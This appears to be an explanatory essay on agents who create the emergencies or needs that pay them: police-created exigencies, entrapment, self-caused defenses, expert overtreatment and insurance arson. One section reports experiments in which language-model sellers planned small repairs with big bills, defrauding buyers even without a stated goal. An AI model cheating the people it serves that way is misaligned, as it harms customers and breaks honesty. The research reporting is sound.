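In the United States, police normally need a warrant to search a home. A magistrate may issue one only if the police show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and specify the place and what they are looking for. Police do not need a warrant in an emergency, known in law as *exigent circumstances*. They may enter to help an injured person, continue chasing a suspect, or stop someone from destroying evidence.

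As in the caretaker's contract, the person who gains the extra power also declares the emergency. A judge may review the decision later, usually because a defendant wants the court to exclude what the police found. Police can also easily cause this kind of emergency, since people with drugs at home may start flushing them when they hear a knock. Courts therefore needed a *causation test*, a rule (also proposed for default insurance) for checking whether the agent itself caused the condition it relies on.

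### A knock on the wrong door

An undercover officer in Lexington, Kentucky, watched a man sell crack cocaine outside an apartment complex and radioed uniformed colleagues to catch him before he got indoors. They ran into a breezeway, heard a door shut and smelled burnt marijuana. The suspect had gone into the apartment on the right. The undercover officer said so over the radio, but his colleagues had already left their cars. They chose the apartment on the left because the smell came from there.

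According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Kentucky v. King* (2011), police officers banged on a door as loudly as they could and shouted that they were the police. They heard people moving, concluded that someone was about to destroy evidence, and kicked the door in. Inside, they found Hollis King, his girlfriend, and a guest who was smoking marijuana, along with some cocaine. King pleaded guilty but kept his right to challenge the search, and the trial court sentenced him to 11 years in prison. The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because the officers should have foreseen that knocking would lead the occupants to destroy evidence.

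### What counts as creating an emergency

A test based only on whether the police caused the emergency would not work. As a federal appeals court said in 1990, "in some sense the police always create the exigent circumstances", because criminals rarely destroy valuable drugs unless they are afraid of the police. Lower courts had therefore required more than causation before denying officers the exception, but they disagreed about what else to require. The Supreme Court rejected four of their tests and one that King's lawyers proposed.

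| Officers would lose the exception if they... | The Court's objection |
|---|---|
| meant to get around the warrant requirement | Judges should assess the circumstances of a search, not the officer's motive |
| could have foreseen that the occupants would destroy evidence | Nobody can say how likely this has to be, and officers must decide quickly |
| had grounds for a warrant and time to get one, but knocked instead | Police may have good reasons to wait, such as wanting to talk to the occupants first |
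| departed from good police practice | The standard is vague, and police agencies should set their own practices |
| led a reasonable person to think they were certain to come in | The answer could depend on an officer's tone of voice or how hard he knocked |

To show the problem with foreseeability, Justice Samuel Alito imagined that the officers had smelled nothing and knew only that the suspect was in one of 20 apartments. He asked whether, if they knocked on a door at random, they could have foreseen that the people inside would start destroying evidence.

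Eight of the nine justices agreed on a narrower test, under which police lose the exception only if they create the emergency by violating the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, or by threatening to violate it. Police may knock on a door, as any private citizen may, and the people inside need not answer. If the occupants try to destroy evidence instead, Alito wrote, they "have only themselves to blame". The Court did not decide whether the exception applies when officers threaten to force their way in unless someone opens the door, though it said there was a strong argument that it should not. The officers in Lexington heard the noises before they announced that they were coming in.

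This test is easy to apply because a judge only has to decide whether the police acted lawfully up to that point. But it doesn't stop police from using a lawful act that reliably produces an emergency. In the earlier formula, knocking has almost no cost $c$ and carries no penalty $F$, so an officer who would rather not apply for a warrant gains from trying it.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, objected that police could now "knock, listen, then break the door down" even if they had plenty of time to get a warrant. She would have required the urgency to exist when the police arrived. The smell of marijuana already gave them probable cause, and some of them could have guarded the apartment while others went to a magistrate. Nothing suggested that the occupants knew the police were nearby before the knock. Unlike the majority's test, her rule would also cover officers who let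 an emergency develop by passing up a clear chance to get a warrant.

The police might also have exaggerated the emergency. People getting up to answer the door make noise too, and the Kentucky court had doubted that the sounds proved anything. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the emergency was real, and sent that question back to Kentucky. The Congressional Research Service's *Warrantless, Police-Triggered Exigent Searches* (2011) suggested that courts worried about manufactured emergencies might now demand better proof that an emergency existed. In 2012 the Kentucky court did so, ruling for King because the sounds were not enough to show that anyone was destroying evidence.

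### Stepping onto a moving car

Officers can put their own lives at risk and then use force to protect themselves. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, a traffic officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes because the car he was driving had unpaid tolls. Barnes began to drive away. Felix drew his gun and jumped onto the doorsill, where he could not see into the car. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots. Barnes stopped the car before he died.

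Barnes's mother sued. The lower courts ruled for Felix because he could reasonably have feared for his life during the two seconds when he was clinging to a moving car. Their "moment-of-threat" rule let them consider only those two seconds, so they could not consider how he came to be in danger.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule. Courts must judge whether force was reasonable from all the circumstances, with no limit on how far back they look, although the moment of the shooting will often matter most. Earlier events can also help the officer's case. In a previous case, five minutes of reckless driving justified shots that police fired when the fleeing car had almost stopped.

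But the Court did not decide whether, or how, creating the danger himself counts against an officer. The lower courts had not considered the relevance of Felix's jump, so the question was not before the justices. Felix's lawyers argued that an officer does not lose the right to defend himself because of an earlier mistake. The Court had left the same question open in 2017, when, as the legal research service Casemine notes, it threw out another appeals court's "provocation rule". That rule had made officers liable for otherwise reasonable force if they had provoked the violence through a separate constitutional violation.

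In September 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied the new standard and again ruled for Felix against Barnes's mother, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025). The court's reason was the immediate risk that a driver fleeing on a busy freeway posed to Felix and the public, according to *Qualified Immunity, On Remand* (2025), a post on the law blog 600 Camp. Judge Patrick Higginbotham, who wrote the opinion, had written in 2024 that he would find a violation if he could consider all the circumstances, according to *Excessive Force* in the Harvard Law Review.

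In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the family's lawyers, Fomby and Fomby (2026), complain that nothing in the case had changed between his two opinions and that the court ruled without full briefs. This is one side's account, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2025) was equally critical, objecting that officers could now use deadly force against anyone who fled a traffic stop. The lawyers ask the Supreme Court to decide whether a risk of flight is enough to justify deadly force, but not what follows when an officer creates the danger.

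A later case shows that officers in the same region do not always win. In December 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025) revived a lawsuit against Jonathan Granado, an officer who had shot Estevan Ramirez as he ran from police. 600 Camp's *Clearly Established, Sort Of* (2026) reports that Granado missed once, then fired six more rounds without warning, four of which hit the back of Ramirez's head and shoulders. Granado asked afterwards whether Ramirez had a gun. The judges thought a jury could find that Ramirez posed no immediate threat. Whether the trigger condition, here an immediate threat, existed at all is often easier to determine than who caused it.

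### Entrapment

Police can also help cause the crime they make an arrest for. In a sting, an undercover officer or informant offers someone a chance to break the law, much as MacDaniel's gang of thief-takers did with Kelly and Ellis. A defendant who says the government talked him into the crime may plead *entrapment*, which leads to an acquittal if the defense succeeds.

Federal courts and most states use a subjective test for entrapment. If government agents induced the crime, the prosecution must prove that the defendant was already disposed to commit it. In a minority of states, courts use an objective test and consider whether the police conduct would have induced a normally law-abiding person to offend. Suppose an informant offers a man with an old drug conviction $50,000 to carry a package across town. His record may defeat the defense under the subjective test, no matter how large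 the offer was. Under the objective test, his record is irrelevant, and the defense may well succeed because the offer was so large. A gullible man who agrees to carry the package for $50 would probably do better under the subjective test.

The subjective test for entrapment requires evidence of the defendant's disposition before the government approached him. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents wrote to a Nebraska farmer under invented names for more than two years before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he was disposed to break the law before the agents first contacted him. His order could not prove that, because the letters might have created the disposition.

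In terrorism cases, prosecutors have used defendants' online statements as evidence of predisposition. Aziz (2023) compiled a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims from 2001 to 2021. Aziz objects that courts accept offensive but lawful social media posts as proof of a disposition to commit terrorism, even when an informant or undercover agent developed and led the plot. The posts at least predate the sting, as *Jacobson* requires. But they are weak evidence of what a defendant would have done if the government had left him alone, because far more people praise violence than commit it.

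*Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, 2015) coded hundreds of prosecutions for signs of entrapment, such as an informant proposing the plot, supplying the means or pressuring the defendant. It found these signs widespread in cases against Muslims and less common in cases against right-wing extremists.

Coding of this kind can show how the government behaved, but not whether a suspect would have attacked without an informant proposing the plot. The coders also had to rely on court papers and news reports, and early conversations with an informant may not have been recorded. The comparison with right-wing cases is more informative than any overall rate, because many of these weaknesses affect both groups. But the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how many suspects already had weapons and a plan.

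The strength of the inducement matters even if nobody can tell which suspects would have acted without it. Suppose informants approach 1,000 people, one of whom would have carried out an attack without encouragement. If the offer persuades him and 2% of the others, the police make 21 arrests and prevent one attack. If a less tempting offer persuades him and 0.1% of the others, they make about two arrests and still prevent one attack. If the agency measures the threat or its own success by arrests, either will appear about ten times greater with the more tempting offer.

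Defendants have had little success arguing entrapment. *Accounting for the (Almost Complete) Failure of the Entrapment Defense* (2019), which draws on 37 interviews with people who knew particular terrorism cases well, reports that compelling claims of entrapment nearly always failed. However, Norris (2020), in *How Entrapment Still Matters*, found that these claims contributed to a few full or partial acquittals, as well as hung juries and lenient sentences. Prosecutors have also dropped charges and let convicted defendants go free because the defense might have succeeded at a retrial.

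Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk propose two changes. First, the government would need a reasonable suspicion of criminal activity before it tried to induce anyone to commit a crime. Second, the entrapment defense would depend on how likely the defendant was to offend without government prompting. The first seems more practical, since investigators could write down their reasons before the sting began. Under the second, a jury would still have to guess what the defendant would have done on his own, though it would have to consider his means and opportunities as well as his opinions.

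### Burning a field to save a town

Courts that exclude evidence or acquit a defendant deny the police what they hoped to gain. Denying someone an emergency power is harder to justify when other people need it to be used. Suppose a man starts a forest fire that threatens a town, and the only way to stop it is to burn a neighbor's field as a firebreak. Burning the field would normally be arson, but the law usually permits it as the lesser evil. Should the law also permit the man who started the fire to burn the field?

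*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) found that American law was inconsistent in how it treated defendants who had caused the conditions for their own defense. Colorado's statute allowed the lesser-evil defense only if the emergency arose "through no conduct of the actor", so a camper whose faulty muffler started a fire would lose the defense even if he had not been careless. Other states took fault into account, but in different ways for different defenses.

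Robinson proposed that the man should keep his defense for burning the field, because the town needs it burned, but that the law should punish him for starting the forest fire earlier, based on what he intended or knew at that time. If he lit the forest to have an excuse for burning the field, he would be guilty of intentionally causing the field's destruction, as well as any offense he committed by lighting the forest.

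The table compares his liability for the field alone.

| How the forest fire began | Permission withheld from anyone who caused the danger | Robinson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty muffler, without carelessness | Intentional burning | None |
| A campfire, by someone who knew it might force him to burn the field | Intentional burning | Reckless destruction |
| On purpose, so that he could burn the field | Intentional burning | Intentional destruction |
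| On purpose, so that firefighters would burn the field | Often none | Intentional destruction |

The bottom row matters when designing a trigger because an agent that causes an emergency may gain from how others respond, and withholding permission from the agent does not affect that gain.

Robinson also argued that withholding the defense might discourage the man from saving the town. This argument is stronger for the unlucky camper, who could avoid an arson charge by driving away, than for the deliberate schemer, who would face punishment for the field under either rule, and for the town too if he let it burn. Withholding the defense would also mean that the man has no right to burn the field, so its owner could lawfully stop him, even though the owner would have to let a neighbor do the same thing.

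Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that the law still mostly denies a defense to defendants who contrived the conditions for it, while most theorists would allow the defense and punish the contriving. He finds it seemingly paradoxical to make seeking a defense a crime. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no paradox, because a person can be guilty when he lights the forest and innocent when he burns the field an hour later. DeGirolami (2009) defends denying the defense to people who created the need purposely, knowingly or recklessly.

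The practical objections are more serious. Robinson conceded that his rule would be complicated, that its facts would be hard to prove, and that the most promising solutions might be unconstitutional. A jury would have to decide what the man was thinking when he lit the fire. The Supreme Court refused to make this kind of inquiry into motive in Lexington, where the earlier act was a lawful knock and there was no obvious offense to punish.

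Robinson's rule is still better when the danger is real, whoever caused it. The townspeople did not start the fire, and it would be perverse to let their houses burn to teach someone else a lesson. Withholding suits the Lexington case better, because the emergency threatened little except the prosecution's evidence, and the police could have avoided it by getting a warrant. Excluding evidence months later also does not prevent an officer who hears a scream from going in.

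Both rules work only if the court finds out who started the fire. A court that mistakes the arsonist for a rescuer cannot deny him the defense or punish him for setting the forest on fire.

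## Doctors, mechanics and others who both diagnose and repair

It can be harder to tell whether a repair was needed than whether there was a forest fire. A driver who pays a garage for a new gearbox may never find out whether the old one needed replacing, because the car would run with the new one either way.

Economists call this kind of service a *credence good*, meaning one whose buyer cannot judge how much of it he needed, even after seeing the result. Examples include car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in a strange city. Wine is not a credence good, because the buyer can tell whether it was good by drinking it. The seller of a credence good decides how serious the problem is and then sells the remedy, much as the caretaker declares the leak that doubles his pay.

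Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways for a mechanic to cheat. He *overtreats* if he replaces more parts than the car needs, *undertreats* if he charges for a repair too small to fix it, and *overcharges* if he bills for work he did not do. Overtreatment and overcharging both involve exaggerating the work the car needed. Overcharging only moves money from the customer to the mechanic, but overtreatment also wastes parts and labor, and in medicine it can harm the patient.

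### When exaggerating the fault pays

Suppose a car is equally likely to have a minor or a major fault. A small repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only a minor fault, while a big repair costs 6 and fixes either fault. A working car is worth 10 to its owner. The garage charges 6 for a small repair and 8 for a big one. If the fault is minor, the garage has three options.

| What the garage does about a minor fault | Garage's profit | Owner's gain |
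|---|---|---|
| Small repair, small bill (honest) | 4 | 4 |
| Big repair, big bill (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 |
| Small repair, big bill (overcharging) | 6 | 2 |

With these prices, exaggerating pays only if the garage can bill for work it hasn't done. Let $p_S$ and $p_B$ be the prices of the small and big repairs, and $c_S$ and $c_B$ their costs. Overcharging pays whenever $p_B > p_S$, but overtreatment beats honesty only when

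$$p_B - c_B > p_S - c_S,$$

that is, when the big repair has the larger profit margin. If the garage raised the price of a big repair from 8 to 11, its margin would be 5 against 4, and it would gain from replacing parts that worked.

A garage that offered only two repairs, earned the same margin on both, and had to do the work it billed for would have no financial reason to misdiagnose. But real experts sell hundreds of treatments, and nobody has found a practical way to equalize the margins on all of them.

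### A market in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues turned this example into a game and had 936 students play it for money. Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who played 16 rounds. Sellers set their prices, and buyers chose whether to trade. If a buyer stayed out, both sides received 1.6. Sellers learned how serious a buyer's problem was only after he agreed to trade.

The researchers tested two rules. Under *liability* the seller had to fix the problem, and under *verifiability* he could bill only for the repair he had done. In theory the market should work perfectly under either rule and collapse with neither. The table gives the results when buyers could not choose between sellers or recognize them from earlier rounds.

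| Rule | Trades that took place | Possible gains achieved | Undertreatment of major faults | Overcharging for minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability worked roughly as predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Sellers could have shown good faith by setting equal margins on small and big repairs, but they did so only about 4% of the time. Even then, they overtreated 40% of the buyers with minor faults, although it earned them nothing extra. Envy may explain this. At prices of 4 and 8, an honest small repair leaves the seller with 2 and the buyer with 6, whereas a needless big repair leaves each with 2. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of such experiments, describes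 a follow-up in which fewer than a quarter of 128 participants maximized their own earnings. Some of the others were generous, and some disliked unequal outcomes or were spiteful.

Competition did not make sellers honest either. With neither rule in force, letting buyers choose among four sellers cut the average price of a big repair from 7.3 to 5.7 and raised trade to 73%, but undertreatment also rose to 73%. A seller who did the big repair at 5.7 would have lost money. Letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% when there was neither rule nor competition, but had little effect when there was a rule.

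Students might not be typical sellers, so other researchers repeated the experiment with 96 car mechanics. Liability again helped, but verifiability again did not. At first, the mechanics overtreated more than the students had, perhaps because customers come back if their car isn't fixed but don't notice an unnecessary part.

Liability is harder to enforce outside the laboratory. Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that a court cannot easily establish whether a patient still has headaches, and that a repaired car may break down a month later for an unrelated reason. Sellers also still have an incentive to exaggerate under liability. In the laboratory, they billed three-quarters of their minor repairs as major ones, though buyers earned about twice as much as they did with no rule because they could count on a working repair.

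### Computers, cars and teeth

Overtreatment was rare in the baseline game, at 2 to 6% of cases, mostly because sellers seldom set prices that made it profitable. Researchers have found more of it by asking real businesses to fix known faults, much as the Seattle television station took clean computers to Office Depot.

Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter published the best-controlled of these field experiments in 2016. They bought identical refurbished computers and disabled one of the two memory modules in each, which produced an error message that any competent repairer would recognize. Undercover customers took the computers to 61 shops, about a quarter of the computer repair shops in Austria. Some customers said they needed a bill, and others said they needed a bill for their insurance. The shops charged an average of €70 when customers didn't mention insurance and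 €129 when they did.

The university's IT department then inspected the computers. Unneeded parts accounted for about a third of the increase, and no shop supplied any unless the customer had mentioned insurance. The rest was for extra working time, about half an hour on average, for a repair that takes 10 to 15 minutes. Because the researchers assigned the two scripts to shops at random, the mention of insurance must have caused the difference. When they later surveyed repair shops, most attributed the difference to insured customers caring less about the bill.

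Bad repairs can result from mistakes as well as fraud. In a study by Henry Schneider, an undercover driver took a car with several planted defects, such as a loose battery cable, to garages 91 times. The mechanics recommended unnecessary repairs on about 30% of visits. On about 80% of visits they missed at least one real defect that they could have charged for fixing, so at least some of the unnecessary repairs were probably mistakes too. Garages charged less for the inspection when the driver claimed to be looking for a regular garage than when the driver claimed to be moving away, but the inspection was no better.

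Dentists disagreed even more. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one test patient with one X-ray to 180 dentists in Switzerland. He had slight decay in the enamel of one tooth, which according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists should not be filled. Fifty dentists (28%) recommended fillings anyway, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. Each proposed between one and six fillings, involving 13 different teeth in total.

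The variety of teeth chosen suggests careless or idiosyncratic diagnosis, because dentists who all wanted to overcharge the same patient could have settled on the same tooth. But Gottschalk and colleagues also found that dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment, with the chance falling by more than a percentage point for each extra day of waiting. This is consistent with dentists recommending treatment to fill empty hours, though patients may also avoid bad dentists, who would then have more free appointments. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference. On ordinary visits, the patient received fewer recommendations for unnecessary treatment when he dressed as a richer man, although dentists motivated simply by greed would be expected to recommend more.

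### Doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe

Chinese hospitals have given doctors a share of what their patients spend at the hospital pharmacy. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, sent pairs of healthy students to the same doctors to report the same flu-like symptoms. Antibiotics do not work against flu. One student in each pair asked a question that showed he knew when antibiotics were appropriate, which reduced the share of visits ending in an antibiotic prescription from 64% to 39%.

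The doctors might have been giving the other students what they thought patients wanted. Currie, Lin and Meng tested this in *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014) by having patients indicate that they would buy the drugs elsewhere, which removed the doctors' financial incentive to prescribe them. They concluded that doctors' incentives, not patients' demands, were mainly responsible for the overuse.

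Fangwen Lu's experiment, also in Chinese hospitals, varied whether patients were insured and where they would buy their drugs. Doctors who expected a share of the sale wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while those who expected no share treated the two groups alike. If insured patients had been getting better drugs because they could afford them, the doctors who expected no share should have prescribed those drugs too.

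In Japan, some doctors can sell drugs and others can only prescribe them. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, the economist Toshiaki Iizuka found that only those who sold drugs responded to differences in profit margins. Lu's evidence is stronger, because Japanese doctors who choose to run a dispensary may differ from the rest in other ways. But together the studies give good reason to separate prescribing from selling, at least where the drug's price affects the prescriber's income.

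Separating diagnosis from repair does not correct ignorance or habit. In a study that sent test patients to public and private health care providers in India, about 70% of providers gave unnecessary treatment, and the rate was high in both sectors.

### Second opinions and the cost of separation

A patient can partly separate diagnosis from treatment by asking another expert before agreeing to the work. If 28% of dentists would fill a healthy tooth, and two dentists decide independently, about 8% of patients like the Swiss one would be told twice that they need a filling. Even then, the dentists might name different teeth. The patient needs the second examination only when the first dentist recommends treatment, which limits the expense.

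Laboratory evidence suggests that second opinions can reduce overtreatment, but the prospect of one did not significantly change what the Swiss dentists recommended. On half the visits, the patient mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to an online diagnosis service and was curious to compare the answers. The dentists may have thought that patients would give an online diagnosis little weight compared with their own examination. A second opinion may therefore protect the patient who gets one without making the first expert more honest.

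Fully separating diagnosis from repair makes everyone pay for two experts. A technician who only diagnoses computers has to open the machine, and the repairer then has to open it again. For a memory fault that takes 15 minutes to fix, the inspection could cost as much as the repair. Separation also causes delays, which are inconvenient for someone with a slow computer but dangerous for someone with a blocked artery.

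Diagnosing a problem may also help a person treat it better. Dulleck and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Christopher Afendulis and Daniel Kessler of patients with coronary artery disease. Having the same doctors diagnose and treat these patients raised the cost of treatment, but under some conditions it also improved their health. Splitting the jobs could therefore save money but leave some patients worse off.

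Separating diagnosis from repair does not always make the diagnostician neutral. A pharmacy can pay doctors for each prescription even if they own no part of the business, so separation has to include a ban on such payments. A diagnostician who is blamed for missed faults but not for needless repairs also has a reason to exaggerate, even if he earns nothing from the repair.

An independent examination seems well worth its cost when treatment is expensive, irreversible and able to wait. For cheap repairs, such as fixing a computer, a fixed price for the whole job may work better because the shop gains nothing by padding its hours. But a fixed price also gives the shop a reason to do too little, so the customer needs a guarantee that the computer will work.

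### Language models as the expert

Economists have recently used language models as sellers. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version of the 2011 market with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping the same costs and values. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. In both experiments, some sellers were told to maximize their own payoff, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and some to maximize the total payoff for both. Others received no goal.

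In the one-round game with neither liability nor verifiability, copies of GPT-5.1 told to maximize their own payoff planned a small repair and a big bill for every buyer, whatever the fault. Copies given no goal planned the same, which is more worrying because a business could deploy a model without intending it to cheat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans were similarly dishonest unless its instructions included some concern for the buyer.

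The instruction to be fair nearly eliminated undertreatment by GPT-5.1, but it led to much more overtreatment in the longer markets. As with the envious students, the cause seems to be that a small repair can leave the buyer well ahead of the seller, while a needless big one closes the gap. Sellers instructed to maximize the total payoff committed very little fraud of any kind, but they set their prices too low to cover their costs. Over 16 rounds with neither rule, the four sellers together lost about 60 while their buyers gained about 405.

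These experiments did not directly test rewards for overtreatment, because a seller that could bill for work it had not done always earned more by doing so than by doing unneeded work. An adviser that earned a commission on every large treatment would have a different incentive and might behave differently.

GPT-5.1 also played the buyers, but badly. They focused on low prices and ignored the incentives that the margins gave sellers. In the 16-round markets with self-interested sellers, being able to recognize a seller reduced the buyers' combined earnings from 160 to 55, less than the roughly 102 they could have earned by never trading. When the sellers had no stated goal, recognition increased the buyers' earnings from 103 to 184. Liability was more dependable and brought every buyer into the one-round market, although self-interested sellers and those with no stated goal still overcharged.

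The models may have cheated partly because they were playing a game. The instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told each model to find a strategy and stay in character. A model that cheats Player B might still be honest with a patient. Erlei partly addressed this objection by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet sell to real people and telling it that its choices affected their earnings. Under verifiability, copies that had seen data on 300 earlier human choices set prices that attracted more buyers and then undertreated them on a large scale. Both models are now outdated, and newer ones may behave differently.

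In Erlei's last experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. Most did, and the two most popular goals by far were maximizing the total payoff and maximizing the seller's own profit. When buyers could see which goal each seller had chosen, they favored those who had chosen total payoff, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. The improvement disappeared when the goals were hidden. Buyers could trust the stated goal because the researcher guaranteed it. In an ordinary market somebody would have to check, and Erlei suggests that disclosure may need regulation to be credible.

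## Fire insurance and owners who burn their buildings

Property owners can have a reason to want a loss if the insurer will pay them more than the property is worth. Customers of the Austrian repair shops had no reason to want a broken computer, although the shops charged more when a customer mentioned insurance.

Suppose a building would sell for 60, not counting the land, and would cost 100 to rebuild. Such gaps are common in declining neighborhoods, where rents are too low to repay the cost of construction. If the insurer pays 100 after a fire destroys the building, the owner gains 40. Insurers can reduce that gain with a *deductible*, the first part of any loss, which the owner bears. They can also cap the payment at the building's market value.

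| Policy | Payment after a total loss | Owner's gain from a fire | Shortfall if the owner rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Pays 100, deductible of 10 | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Capped at 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Capped at 60, deductible of 10 | 50 | −10 | 50 |
| Capped at 60, deductible of 30 | 30 | −30 | 70 |

The last column shows what these safeguards cost an honest owner whose building burns by accident. With both the cap and the small deductible, an owner who commits arson loses money, but an honest owner is left 50 short of the cost of a new building. Raising the deductible to 30 gives the insurer a margin in case it has overvalued the building, but adds another 20 to the shortfall.

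A cap can also become too high when a building loses value. If the value drops to 35 after the insurer has set the cap at 60, a fire still pays 50 with the small deductible, and the owner gains 15. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Michael Eriksen and James Carson, who found that total and suspicious fires both increase when local house prices fall.

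### The FAIR plans

In the 1960s American insurers were abandoning poor city neighborhoods, and riots gave them another reason to leave. A presidential panel reported in January 1968 that over 40% of businesses and nearly 30% of residents in high-poverty neighborhoods had too little insurance because they had trouble getting it. Congress then authorized Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, state pools that insured owners whom ordinary insurers had turned down. By September 1977 the plans had insured over 5.7 million properties.

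The plans met a need, but their rules made over-insurance easy. They had to ignore neighborhood conditions, such as crime or a high risk of fire, when deciding whether to insure a building. All the insurers in a state usually shared the losses, so no single company had much reason to demand careful checks. Many plans paid replacement cost minus depreciation, which in a declining area could far exceed the market value. GAO's *Arson-for-Profit* (1978) found that three of the nine plans its auditors visited never refused the amount of coverage an owner requested. Most plans also had to give 30 days' notice before canceling a policy, which gave a dishonest owner a month to burn the building while it was still insured.

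In *Born in Flames* (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield describes what some landlords did with this insurance. Carmine Lanni bought an apartment building on Belmont Avenue in the Bronx for $5,000. His insurance policy valued it at $250,000 (The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*). In the summer of 1976 he hired a local handyman to set fire to it with 17 families inside, but the handyman botched the job and the building survived. Between 1970 and 1981 the Bronx lost about 100,000 homes, a fifth of its housing, to arson and abandonment (Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*).

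Insurers paid out $10 million in the South Bronx in 1974. Ansfield argues that they tolerated these losses because they made far more money from investing premiums than from selling insurance, and an inflated valuation brought in a larger premium to invest. By 1977 only five of 27 FAIR plans had ever made an underwriting profit, but underwriting profit excludes investment income. The agents who sold policies earned more on larger ones. An arsonist told a Senate subcommittee that an owner who asked for $10,000 of coverage would be pushed into taking $25,000.

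Many politicians and journalists blamed the tenants. New York's senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan declared, "People don't want housing in the South Bronx, or they wouldn't burn it down." Suspicion also fell on people who had lost their homes. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Arson in America* (1979) includes the testimony of a New York mother whom the city refused to reimburse after a fire until investigators cleared her of arson, because she had been through another fire three years earlier. In 1975, however, police stopped two landlords over a broken taillight and found them in blackface with two explosive devices.

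Ansfield's best evidence that tenants were not to blame is that the fires largely spared public housing and thousands of run-down apartments that the city took over when landlords stopped paying their taxes. Public housing may have been safer for other reasons, but the city's run-down apartments were in much the same state as the ones that burned, and differed mainly in having no landlord who could collect on a policy.

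### How much of it was arson for profit

The statistics from this period are poor. For 1977 the American Insurance Association estimated 240,000 arson fires nationwide, costing $1.6 billion, while the US Fire Administration counted 177,000 incendiary or suspicious ones. The Senate subcommittee's figure of 30,000 buildings burned in the South Bronx in ten years is hard to believe. If the whole borough lost 100,000 homes, those buildings would have averaged at most about three apartments each, and many Bronx apartment houses were much larger.

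FAIR plans had a disproportionate share of arson. A Massachusetts official estimated that 40% of the state's arson involved its plan, which wrote only 15% of the fire insurance. In Illinois, a local loss bureau said that a third of the fire claims the plan paid were for deliberately set fires. But these plans insured buildings that other insurers refused, so they would have had more fires even if no owner had burned a building for the insurance money. GAO found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson.

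Ellen and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing states. Among 43 large cities, those in states that adopted FAIR plans early had 32% more building fires after 1968 than expected from their earlier trends and from the other cities. On that estimate, the plans accounted for about 24% of building fires in the early-adopting cities, though given the margin of error the share could be anywhere from 4% to 40%.

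In states that adopted plans early, neighborhoods that private insurers had left lost many more old homes than other neighborhoods in the same cities. There was little such difference in states without early plans. The estimated effect was a loss of 313 homes per census tract, or 30% of the 1950 stock. It was large for rental buildings and close to zero for owner-occupied homes. Tenants in the other states had similar grievances and similar landlords, so it is hard to blame tenants for this pattern.

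A reasonable guess is therefore that insurance money caused about a quarter of big-city building fires, and probably a larger share in the South Bronx. The estimate includes some fires that nobody set, because a landlord who expects a good payout has less reason to repair the wiring. It leaves out arson under ordinary policies, which could also over-insure a building. Joe Flood's 2010 book *The Fires* puts more weight on cuts to fire protection. New York had only 35 fire marshals left to investigate arson after its 1975 budget crisis, which must have made arson safer for landlords. But cuts to the fire department don't explain why the city's own apartments were spared.

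### Stolen cars and sore backs

An insurer that sees more claims from well-insured customers cannot easily tell whether they are staging losses, taking less care, or facing higher risks. The economist Georges Dionne and his colleagues found ways to separate these explanations in two kinds of insurance.

Ordinary car insurance covers what the car is worth at the time of the loss. *Replacement cost and replacement insurance*, from Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, gives the example of a $30,000 truck that is worth $10,000 a few years later, for which the insurer would pay at most $10,000. Drivers can buy an add-on that pays for a new vehicle instead, usually for the first 24 months. Suppose the truck is worth $20,000 when the add-on is about to expire. The owner would gain $10,000 by having it stolen in the last week of coverage, but nothing by having it stolen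 a week later.

Dionne and Gagné (2002) compared thefts at different points in those 24 months, and thefts of whole cars with partial thefts, such as a missing stereo. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

- If drivers who expected thefts were the ones buying the add-on, they should have more thefts of both kinds throughout.
- If the add-on made drivers careless, both kinds should increase, most of all near the end.
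- If drivers were staging thefts, only thefts of whole cars should increase, and only near the end, because a missing stereo doesn't entitle anyone to a new car.

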